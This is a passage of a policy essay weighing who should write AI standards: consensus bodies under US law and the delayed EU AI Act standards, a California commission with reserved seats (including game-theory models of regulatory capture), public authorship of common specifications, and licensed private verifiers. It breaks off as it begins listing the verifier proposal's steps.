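Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 already requires U.S. federal agencies, by default, to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. The agency still sets the objective, and the standard is a way to reach it. The Act also requires agencies to consult these bodies and to take part in their work when that serves the public interest.

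If an agency declines a consensus standard as impractical or in conflict with the law, its head must send the Office of Management and Budget an explanation. Circular A-119 lists what counts as impractical. An agency can decline a standard that would:

- fail to serve the needs of its programme;
- be infeasible, inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient;
- be inconsistent with the agency's mission;
- impose more burdens, or be less useful, than another standard.

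The reasons for the policy are mostly economic. The government saves the cost of writing its own standards, suppliers do not have to make one product for the state and another for everyone else, and agencies can draw on private expertise. These reasons apply to AI as much as to fire doors, but the policy also depends on agency staff being able to tell when a standard is inadequate, which is much harder for AI.

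An agency must explain itself to the Office of Management and Budget when it declines a standard but not when it accepts a weak one, though it must still justify any regulation that uses the standard. This mildly encourages agencies to accept standards, which seems reasonable where consensus standards are usually good. A state could copy the arrangement and make it more even by requiring published reasons for adopting a standard as well as for declining one. The July version of SB 813 included a preference for existing audit standards but would not have required the commission to explain a departure from them.

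### Europe's late standards

The main objection to relying on standards bodies is that they are slow, and a regulator who waits for them has nothing to enforce. Europe's AI Act is the obvious example. CEN and CENELEC missed the European Commission's first deadline of April 2025, and then a second in August 2025. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) reports that one harmonised standard, EN 18286, has reached the Official Journal and the rest are still in development.

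The Commission's original request listed ten subjects. The table draws on the Parliament's briefing and the drafts that Luxembourg's standards office listed in July 2026. "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject of the request | Document | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published by July, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
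| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness (two subjects) | Planned in 2025 as a part of prEN 18229 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Nearly three and a half years after the request, one subject in ten has a finished standard with legal effect. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A provider that follows the standard fully must still work out for itself how to satisfy the rules on risk management, data and human oversight.

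The delay in the standards also postponed part of the law. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the regulation's recitals attribute the change to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities.

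The delay is sixteen months for the first group of systems and twelve for the second, but its effects on the public last longer. A high-risk system put on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although stricter terms apply to systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Legislators did, however, fix the new dates regardless of whether the standards are ready, so companies may have to comply without them.

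Defenders of the standards bodies can reply that the task was unusual. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the final Act appeared in July 2024, so the committee began drafting for a law that could still change. It could not reuse ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, because the Commission judged it unsuitable for the quality management duty. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems that any author would have had to solve, in the level of technical detail and in how the standards fitted together. The Commission did not offer a quicker text, and wrote in February 2026 that it had no plans at that stage to issue common specifications.

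The dates for EN 18286 give this reply some support. Twenty-nine months passed between the Commission's request and the working group's agreement on a draft. Public comment, approval and the Commission's assessment took place in the roughly twelve months between that agreement and the citation in the Official Journal. These formal safeguards took up less than a third of the total time, and a public commission starting from scratch might not have reached a draft much faster. It could have been somewhat faster, because it could settle disagreements by majority vote while a working group keeps looking for agreement.

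JTC 21 also worked on other projects. By July 2026 it had published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, while its risk management standard was still a draft. In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until public comment on the requested standards was complete. A regulator that depends on a private body cannot set that body's priorities as it could its own staff's.

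In October 2025 the board went further and allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without the formal vote if the national bodies had already voted in favour at the public comment stage. It also asked for small drafting groups to finish the six most delayed drafts and pass them to the working groups for final comments. Some of the committee's experts objected, and its chair prepared a plan to take account of their concerns. The public comment stage remains, but fewer people now write the text and there is one less chance to stop it. This weakens the argument that consensus standards are hard to capture because many people help write them.

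A regulator that adopts only finished documents avoids the wait. In July 2026, Luxembourg's standards office counted 44 published standards from SC 42 and another 48 in development. The published standards that the office considers most important cover terminology, data quality, the robustness of neural networks, transparency and management systems. None of their titles mentions the dangers that most worry Californian legislators, such as help with biological weapons or models that escape their developer's control. In November 2025, SC 42 was still developing its documents on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on the risks of generative AI.

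Europe has the same gap. By October 2026 the European Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which include large language models. It directs their developers to a code of practice instead, and following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. A government commission could adopt a respectable established standard today for how a company organises its AI work, but for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release, it would mostly have to choose among the developers' own frameworks.

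## The case for a commission with reserved seats for industry, labour, academia and civil society

A commission that has to choose among AI developers' own frameworks needs members who can argue with the developers. Supporters of reserved seats want the law to guarantee such members by reserving seats for groups that want different things from a standard. A developer's representative can explain what a test would cost, and someone from a union or consumer group has a reason to ask what a cheaper test would miss. A permanent commission can also revise a standard by vote, which should be quicker than passing a new law.

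### The supporters' letters on SB 813

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made the argument about speed in its letter supporting California's proposed commission. According to the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis, the group warned that technical requirements in a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation" and preferred a standing body that could update them. It also liked that the commission would set standards and independent auditors would apply them.

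The commission could have been quicker than the Legislature, but SB 813 did not ensure it. The bill set a date for creating the commission (1 July 2027) but none for its first standard. A standing body can take years to act. A 2016 law required California's workplace safety regulator to propose a rule on indoor heat by January 2019, but the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which also has reserved seats, did not adopt one until June 2024.

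The Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that reviews how California's government works, also supported the bill. It cited its 2024 report, which had recommended an AI Council to oversee the state's use of AI. That recommendation supports having one central body, but it is little help in deciding who should sit on a body that writes standards for private developers.

Encode's position was "support if amended". The appointments it wanted the Legislature to make would not have directly changed the balance between industry and everyone else.

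In the passages the committee quotes, none of the letter writers explains why a commission of rival interests would write a better standard. In his own announcement, McNerney described the members as industry experts, academics and public officials, leaving out the labour and civil society seats in his bill. The best explanation comes from a much older theory of how regulators enforce rules.

### The game between a firm and its regulator

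Ian Ayres, an American economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed giving public interest groups a formal place in regulation, an arrangement they called tripartism. They argued in *Tripartism* (1991) that the conditions that help a firm and its regulator cooperate also help the firm capture the regulator.

They started from a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory deals with a pollution agency. The factory can cooperate by finding efficient ways to cut its sulphur emissions, or it can evade the rules. The agency can enforce flexibly and overlook technical breaches, or it can insist on the letter of every rule. Ayres and Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) gives Scholz's payoffs for a year:

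| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency insists on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading whether or not the agency is strict, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict whether or not the firm evades. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if each follows its own interest, they end up in the bottom right corner, with less sulphur removed and a higher bill than if both had cooperated.

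The regulator and the firm can escape this dilemma if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Under a strategy known as tit for tat, each side cooperates until the other stops, then retaliates until the other cooperates again. This works only if both care enough about future rounds. If T is the payoff from exploiting a cooperative opponent, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual hostility and S from being exploited, the weight each side puts on the next round must be greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With Scholz's numbers, both fractions are one half. The weight depends partly on how likely the two are to meet again, so cooperation is easier when the same officials deal with the same firms for years.

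Those long relationships also make bribery and favours easier, because each side has time to learn whether the other will keep a corrupt bargain. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite studied 96 Australian regulators in the 1980s and found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms, and less likely to prosecute, when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same companies, and hired many inspectors from that industry. A regulator of frontier AI developers would probably fit this description closely. The usual protection against corruption is to rotate staff, but rotation also makes cooperation harder.

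Ayres and Braithwaite added capture to the model by supposing that lobbying makes the agency care about the firm's payoff as well as its own. Scholz's figures are evenly spaced, so they can be rescaled to 4, 3, 2 and 1 for each side, with 4 the best outcome. When the firm evades and the agency stays flexible, the firm gets 4 and the agency gets 1. An agency that gives the firm's payoff a weight of α and its own a weight of 1 − α values this outcome at 1 + 3α. Retaliating would give both sides 2, so once α rises above one third, the agency would rather let the firm cheat than retaliate.

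If the regulator and the firm had been cooperating, society clearly loses from the deal. If they had been fighting, the firm's savings might exceed the extra harm, though Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that they often would. Even then, the deal is unfair to firms that obey the law.

But caring about the firm can also make an agency behave better. An agency that cares only about sulphur is tempted to let a firm invest in a cleaner process and then demand the legally required equipment as well. Doing so is worth 4 to an uncaptured agency and 4 − 3α to a captured one, while mutual cooperation is worth 3, so the temptation disappears when α is above the same threshold of one third. Ayres and Braithwaite called this "efficient capture", because it can move both sides from hostility to cooperation. With these payoffs, though, an agency captured enough to lose this temptation would also tolerate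 cheating, so the firm would cheat. With other payoffs, the useful effect can start at a lower level of capture than the harmful one.

Reiss (2012), a law review article on industry's ties to regulators, likewise argues that closeness can serve the public and that whether it does in a given case is an empirical question. This is a reason to include industry members on a standards commission, since they can stop the others from adopting a requirement that costs a lot and achieves little. The problem is keeping that benefit without letting those members weaken the requirements that matter.

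### Adding a public interest group

Under tripartism, a public interest group gets all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. The group might be a union in a workplace safety case or an environmental group in a pollution case.

This changes the game because any one group can punish a firm that cheats, even if the agency does nothing. The firm can cheat safely only if it has won over the agency and every group that could sue. Suppose winning over the agency costs $600,000 a year, and cheating saves the firm $1 million a year compared with cooperating. The lobbying then pays. If the firm must also win over one group at the same price, it spends $1.2 million and does better to cooperate. The cost rises further if members can vote out a leader who has been won over, or leave and start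 a new group.

The group can also make things worse by attacking a firm that is cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that this often happens because the group has been shut out. A group that cannot tell whether the firm is cheating does better by attacking, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the firm is cooperating and 2 instead of 1 if it is cheating. A group with full information can attack only the firms that are cheating. Its leaders may still prefer a public fight to a quiet agreement, because fights attract members and donations, and some may be using the group to start a political career.

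Ayres and Braithwaite had little evidence on this. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may cause complaints. Joseph Rees studied workplaces where joint committees of managers and workers replaced most government inspections. The committees settled most problems easily, but in serious disputes managers sometimes announced what the rules required, and the workers gave way. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that weak or apathetic groups are a bigger problem than zealous ones. A civil society member of a commission could likewise attend every meeting without influencing its decisions.

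Critics thought the theory too optimistic. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimated the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* recommends trying such arrangements one facility at a time, where the participants have some interests in common and the representatives answer to the people they represent. A state AI commission is far from meeting these conditions. Californians who use chatbots, unlike workers in a factory, have no way to remove the person who speaks for them. Texas Politics' *Special Interest Theory and Group Competition* describes a related theory in which powerful groups compete to control an agency and the average citizen is not a major factor.

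A more important limit for AI standards is that Ayres and Braithwaite were describing how to enforce rules that a legislature had already settled. They said that a single interest group would be too narrow a basis for writing rules. Part of their argument is that a firm bargains for less than the law requires and a public interest group for more, so having both present should bring the result closer to the law. This reasoning applies only where a law already exists.

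For SB 813's minimum standard, rival commission members could have held each other to existing state law. For the advanced standard, they would have had to decide the target themselves, and a compromise between two positions is not necessarily safe.

The civil society member would also have had only part of what tripartism requires. The member would have had a seat and presumably the same information as the other commissioners, but the bill gave the commission no power to demand information from developers. The member also could not have sued anyone for ignoring a standard, since the standards were voluntary.

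In the early 1980s, John Braithwaite, who co-wrote *Tripartism*, ran the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the national standards association's committees at a time. *Tripartism* describes how the federation sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes instead. The association kept the federation informed because it expected political trouble otherwise. The paper also quotes Ross Cheit, who wrote a book on safety standards and took the opposite view, that what matters is who actually takes part. For AI, the federation's approach would require public drafts and a group with enough expertise to notice when a draft has gone wrong.

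### How other public bodies divide their seats

American law already includes several ways of balancing interests on a committee, from fixed seats to a general instruction.

| Body | Who has a seat | Who chooses | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board | Two from management, two from labour, one expert in occupational health, one in occupational safety, one member of the public | Governor | At least four of the seven must vote for a standard |
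| Committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 | No fixed seats, but membership must be fairly balanced in points of view and in the work to be done | Usually the agency it advises | Gives advice, and officials decide |
| Committees under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 | Normally up to 25 people, for the interests a rule would significantly affect and the agency itself | The agency, after a public notice inviting applications | Unanimously, unless the members agree on another rule |
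| SB 813's commission, July text | Two from business, one accountant, one academic, one from civil society, one for workers, the Attorney General | Governor (four), Speaker (one), Senate Rules Committee (one), Attorney General sits by right | The bill did not specify |

The workplace board's formula is the most relevant to SB 813, because that board is also Californian and has seven members. It gives labour as many seats as management, and the other three members must come from outside both groups. SB 813 gave workers one seat and business two, or three counting the accountant.

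A formula for allocating seats does not determine how members will think, though. *Governor Newsom announces appointments 7.14.2026* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) listed five appointments to the board. One was a union official who had previously managed construction projects for builders. Another was an industrial hygienist who had spent 22 years at Kaiser Aluminum, finishing as a vice president. Their experience on both sides may be useful, but it means that seat labels give only a rough idea of a board's sympathies.

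The Advisory Committee Act has the opposite weakness, because an agency that wants a friendly committee has a lot of room to decide what "fairly balanced" means. Negotiated rulemaking gives each interest a veto by default, which protects a lone consumer representative but also lets a lone company block an agreement. It also depends on who gets a seat. *Tripartism* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency's early negotiations were generally popular, but that critics called them a "closed shop".

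### Counting votes on the SB 813 commission

Even after Encode's amendment, the Governor would have chosen four of the seven members, and the terms of office would have strengthened that majority. All appointees would have served four-year, unstaggered terms. A commission formed by the July 2027 deadline would have started a few months after a new governor took office, and its members' terms would have ended a few months after the 2031 inauguration. Each governor could therefore have chosen four members within months of taking office.

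The members' financial interests are harder to count, because several of them could have gained from either a lax or a strict standard.

| Seat | Possible gain from a lax standard | Possible gain from a strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Larger AI business | Lower costs, and an easy audit to show a court | Costs that smaller rivals cannot afford |
| Smaller AI business | Lower costs | Sales, if it makes testing or safety tools |
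| Accountant | More companies willing to buy an audit | More work in each audit |
| Academic | Little, unless they own shares in a developer | More demand for research on testing |
| Civil society | Little, unless a donor has a stake | A success to show supporters |
| Workers | Jobs at companies that build AI | Protection from harmful systems at work |
| Attorney General | Little | Clearer evidence for enforcing state law |

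A business that only uses AI, such as a hospital, might also want strict standards for the developers it buys from. Cheit found similar cases in American standard-setting. Insurers pushed for tough standards to reduce their losses, and sellers of safety equipment had an obvious reason to want them too. Commission members with interests like these can offset a developer's influence even if they care little about the public.

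The most profitable standard for an auditor might be long and detailed but easy to pass, because few companies would pay for a voluntary audit they expected to fail. The accountant would therefore not simply have wanted strict standards.

The accountant and the two business representatives would have been one vote short of a majority of the seven members, but they could probably still have won a vote when only four or five members attended. The bill set no quorum, so the usual common-law rule would probably have applied. Under that rule, which the US Supreme Court applied to the Federal Trade Commission in 1967, a majority of members must be present, and a majority of those present can decide.

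The commission never met, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the three commercial members always attend and vote together, and the Attorney General, the only member the July text allowed to send a deputy, is always represented. Suppose also that the academic, the civil society member and the workers' representative each independently miss one meeting in five. At least two of these three would be missing at about 10% of meetings, and the commercial members could then pass a standard even if everyone else present voted against it.

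Requiring four votes in favour, as the workplace board does, would prevent this. The three commercial members would always need another member's vote, however many others were absent. Legislators sometimes write such details into a bill. The California Legislature's *AB 2471*, a 2026 bill on the state's Seismic Safety Commission, provides for 17 members, and CalMatters reports that it would set the quorum at nine. But a quorum alone is weak protection, because if a majority of those present could decide, five of the 17 members could pass a decision.

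A four-vote rule does not help pass a demanding standard that the commercial members oppose. All four of the other members would have to attend and agree, and on the same assumptions they would all be present at only about half of the meetings. Developers who wanted no standard would get their way whenever the vote failed, because under the bill a failed vote would have left things as they were. Letting every member send a deputy would help with attendance. A second labour seat, as on the workplace board, would let the other members pass a standard even if one of them was absent or disagreed.

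## The case for public officials writing the standards themselves

A third group thinks that officials who answer to elected politicians should decide how much risk the public should accept. Members of a standards committee do not answer to elected politicians, and neither do most members of a commission with reserved seats. On this view, outside experts should advise, but a public office should decide the text of the standards.

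### Political choices in technical documents

The EU designed its product laws to separate political decisions from technical ones. Under the New Legislative Framework, EU institutions decide what the law must achieve and standards bodies work out how to achieve it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that the AI Act, then still under negotiation, breaks this division. For example, the draft law required a biometric identification system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a level. Somebody still has to decide how many innocent people a system may match to a suspect, and the Act in effect left that decision to standards bodies or the companies.

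Bias is an even clearer example. Suppose a recruitment tool screens 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are suitable for the job, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are. The tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
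| Share of the group shortlisted | 56% | 38% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 86% | 63% |

The tool makes errors at the same rate for both groups, so by one measure it is fair. But it shortlists far fewer people from group B, and those it shortlists are less likely to be suitable than those from group A. No tool can equalise all three measures when the groups have different proportions of suitable people. An engineer can calculate each measure, but choosing which one the law should require means choosing who bears the harm from the tool's mistakes.

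*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a political science paper on standards bodies, accepts that experts can legitimately make such choices and cites central banks as a precedent. Its criteria are whether the experts are free of vested interests, reason soundly and draw on a wide enough range of expertise, and whether democratic bodies keep enough control over them. It concludes that the EU's arrangement for AI falls short on transparency, inclusiveness and accountability. The central bank comparison also helps the critics because politicians usually give a central bank a goal, such as stable prices, that is fairly easy to measure. The AI Act gives the standards committee words like "appropriate", which are harder to measure success against.

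### Yeung and Shaw's two tracks

Karen Yeung, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, turned this argument into a proposal in 2025. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises it. They don't want to abolish private standard-setting, which they think works well for making products compatible and for minimum levels of health and safety. Instead, they would sort standards into two tracks:

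- **Track 1.** CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, would keep writing standards that mainly serve compatibility or basic health and safety.
- **Track 2.** The European Commission would preside over the drafting where a product affects many kinds of people in many settings. This includes cases where their interests conflict directly with the provider's, or where protecting them is politically contentious.

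Track 2 would use common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission issues itself. Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act's high-risk standards on this track and wanted the Commission to draft them through an open public process. When it became clear that JTC 21 would miss its August 2025 deadline, they saw an opportunity for the Commission to take over.

It is hard to decide which subjects belong on Track 2. Parents and toy makers also have conflicting interests over how fast a toy may burn, so a strict reading of Track 2 could cover much of what standards bodies do now. A looser reading would invite companies to lobby over which track a subject belongs on. Yeung and Shaw acknowledged that somebody still had to work out the criteria and the procedure.

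Dividing the work by question might be easier than dividing it by product. For a recruitment tool, officials could decide which measure of bias counts and how large a gap is tolerable, and a standards committee could write the method for measuring that gap. The committee could keep most of the work on logging, where the main questions are what a system records and in what format. This division would need far fewer officials than having them write everything, although a committee can still weaken a threshold by how it defines the test.

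The Ada Lovelace Institute had considered similar options two years earlier. It suggested three ways to bring more civil society groups into the private standards process: widening the categories of organisation that the EU funds and entitles to take part, giving grants to more individual experts, and setting up a central hub to support them. But it doubted that wider participation would supply the legal and political guidance that JTC 21 lacked, so it also proposed common specifications and a public benchmarking institute, which would take up questions that the committee avoided or answered badly.

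The institute described its research as inconclusive. It interviewed only a few people, partly because most of the names of JTC 21's experts were not public, and many civil society participants in its workshop knew too little about European standards to contribute much. Its account of why civil society groups stay away depends more on those interviews than its legal analysis of the draft Act does.

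### What the law allows the Commission to write

The AI Act does let the Commission issue common specifications, but only as a fallback. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 41*, as legislators passed it in 2024, the Commission must first have asked a European standards body for a harmonised standard. One of four things must then have gone wrong:

1. no standards body accepted the request;
2. the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
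3. the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights;
4. the standards do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must not already cite a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect one to be cited within a reasonable period. The Commission then consults an advisory forum and submits its text to a committee of member state representatives. A provider that follows the resulting text gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

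These conditions make Article 41 much weaker than Yeung and Shaw's second track. If a standards body later produces a standard that is cited in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal its own text on the same requirements. The condition about fundamental rights seems to fit their argument, but the Commission can use it only if it also keeps the inadequate standard out of the Official Journal.

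Article 41 also has gaps. It lets the Commission write common specifications for the requirements on high-risk systems themselves, such as risk management and human oversight, but not for the provider's duty to have a quality management system, the only subject with a finished standard. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so it could not write common specifications for them without first asking a private body to write standards.

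A company that disagrees with the officials may still depart from a common specification if it can justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, though doing so is expensive.

### What the capture critics have shown

Supporters of public authorship often point to evidence of industry influence over AI policy. Birhane and colleagues' study has the largest collection of examples. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and combined their findings with earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil. They identified 27 mechanisms of industry influence in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

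They then applied the list to two sets of articles. One was a random sample of 25 from a collection the experts had built. The other was 75 Reuters articles published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the last negotiations on the AI Act. They reduced 24,629 search results to these 75 by filtering for source, keywords and relevance and then sampling what was left.

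Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, where people move between government and industry, appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The articles in the experts' collection were gathered because they concerned capture, so their percentages cannot show how common lobbying is. The Reuters articles are better for that purpose, but they still reflect what one news agency chose to report.

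Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label that one of them thought the evidence did not support. That is a reasonable method, but the low initial agreement suggests that another pair of readers might have produced a different final list.

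The study shows the range of tactics and the arguments used with them. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 of the articles and complaints about red tape in 15. But news articles are a poor source of evidence about influence on technical standards, since reporters are rarely present when a working group rewords a clause.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments think about, and 13 brought up advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned industry influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

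Interviews can uncover things that newspapers miss, such as an official's reliance on a company for technical explanations. But the figures count how many experts raised a subject, not how often it happens or how much it matters. The experts also read the same news and talk to each other, so 15 mentions are not 15 independent observations. Neither study makes the before-and-after comparison of a rule's text that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

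Both studies are also mostly about companies influencing governments. Birhane and colleagues' list includes governments adopting the industry's framing. In four of the ten revolving-door cases they found, public officials still had a stake in a company while in office. These findings support keeping companies at a distance, but they complicate the case for having officials write the standards.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

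The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is the closest AI regulation has come to testing public authorship of standards. The voluntary code sets out how developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT can meet their duties under the AI Act on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, as chairs and vice-chairs, and they, rather than officials, drafted the code in four working groups. About a thousand people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Everyone could comment on the drafts, but the model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office said this was because the developers would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe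 Observatory, a campaign group, criticised the workshops as privileged access.

The chairs published three drafts before the final version. The change that angered civil society groups most came in the third, in March 2025, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory with a powerful model had to assess to a list of further risks to consider. Birhane and colleagues repeat the critics' charge that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. They cite an opinion article from before the code was final, but the final text largely bears it out. It tells developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the four risks it always requires them to assess are these:

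- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

It is harder to say whether the developers caused the change. They wanted a shorter list and had better access. But some safety researchers also thought the code should concentrate on catastrophic risks, and the Act reserves these duties for "systemic" risks, which gave the chairs a legal reason to be selective. Nobody can tell how much each of these factors mattered without a record of what the developers said in their workshops and how the chairs responded.

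AI developers were divided over the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, though Google said it worried that the code could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. The refusal of one of the largest developers suggests that the industry had not completely captured the code, although a company might reject a weak code in the hope of getting an even weaker one.

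The code shows that a publicly appointed group can work quickly. It was finished a little over nine months after the chairs were appointed, about ten weeks past the legal deadline, while the working group on EN 18286 took 29 months to agree on a draft. The comparison overstates the code's advantage, because the code is less detailed than a standard that an auditor could check line by line. But the chairs could also settle disagreements themselves, which a consensus committee cannot do.

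Because the code was voluntary, developers had leverage that committee seats would not have given them. Everyone involved knew that a code no major developer signed would be an embarrassment. The Commission had leverage of its own, since the Act allowed it to impose common rules if the code was unfinished or inadequate by 2 August 2025. A common specification would put officials in a stronger position, because a company cannot make it fail by declining to sign.

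### Staff, time and pressure on officials

The most practical objection is that governments lack the staff. AI developers can outbid any civil service for engineers who understand frontier models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that Commission officials told EU lawmakers in October 2025 that they had neither the time nor the resources to write common specifications.

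Four months later, the Commission expressed more confidence in its abilities. It told the European Ombudsman that reviewing the draft standards had confirmed that it had the expertise to assess them, with help from its own research centre. The two statements are compatible, since assessing a text is easier than writing one, but together they suggest that the Commission is short of staff time more than knowledge. It could also borrow experts, as it did for the code, but it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because many people who know frontier models well have worked for a developer or taken money from one.

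The objection that officials lack time to write standards has weakened since the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). At the code's pace, a team that started when the officials said there was no time would have finished just before the original August 2026 deadline. That assumes the Commission could have written texts on several subjects at once, which is doubtful with the staff it had. Still, legislators chose to wait sixteen more months for the private standards rather than pay for public ones.

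Private standards bodies also take shortcuts, as CEN and CENELEC did with their most delayed drafts. If a few people will finish the text either way, there is a good argument for having a public body choose them.

A deeper objection is that officials can be captured without any committee. The classic evidence of capture is about public rule-writers. Stigler studied the truck weight limits that state legislatures set, and Wagner described information capture at a government agency that writes its own rules. An official drafting a test for frontier models would rely on the developers for most of the information about those models, just as a committee would.

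The Commission's choice of advisers has already caused a dispute over a possible conflict of interest. It appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of Siemens's supervisory board, as its unpaid special envoy for industrial AI until March 2027. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reports, citing Politico Europe, that Siemens had lobbied to take products covered by the EU's machinery rules out of the AI Act. Transparency International, Corporate Europe Observatory and other groups complained. The Ombudsman is examining whether the Commission handled the possible conflict properly, but has made no finding of wrongdoing. The Commission says the envoy's report will be public.

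Outsiders have ways to challenge a public body. The Snabe case came to light and went to an investigator because the Commission is subject to the Ombudsman. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so when campaigners wanted the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, they had to ask the Commission, which replied that it held no such documents. The advantage is limited, though, since the Commission withheld documents about the Snabe appointment from members of the European Parliament.

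The last objection is that the European Commission does not want to use its power to write common specifications. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it praised private standards for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Officials would write that guidance too, but it would not carry the presumption of conformity, and they would not have to consult an advisory forum and a committee of member states, as Article 41 requires for common specifications. The Commission could therefore write the rules in practice with fewer checks than if it had used the power that legislators gave it.

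The Commission's position has moved slightly since. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the EU's general rules on standards. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the changes would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and set firmer deadlines for the standards it requests. The proposal would also let companies use interim drafts to help show compliance. The Commission still describes common specifications as a back-up for when standards are not ready, so the proposal addresses late standards, not Yeung and Shaw's complaint that private committees should not be making these choices at all. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

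## The case for licensing private verifiers

A government that cannot hire enough engineers to write AI standards could license private organisations to do the technical work. The government would decide what results it wants, and the licensed organisations would choose the tests, check AI companies and compete for their business.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the fullest version of this idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, a company that the proposal would regulate. They published the first version of the paper in 2019 and the latest in a law journal in 2026.

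Proponents of licensing private verifiers start from two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures cannot turn a word like "safe" into something testable as fast as AI changes. The second, the democratic deficit, is that if governments leave that work to standards bodies, unelected engineers end up making political choices. Proponents also doubt that standards bodies solve the technical deficit, because a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 still decides for itself what fairness means and how to measure it.

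Their alternative works in five steps:

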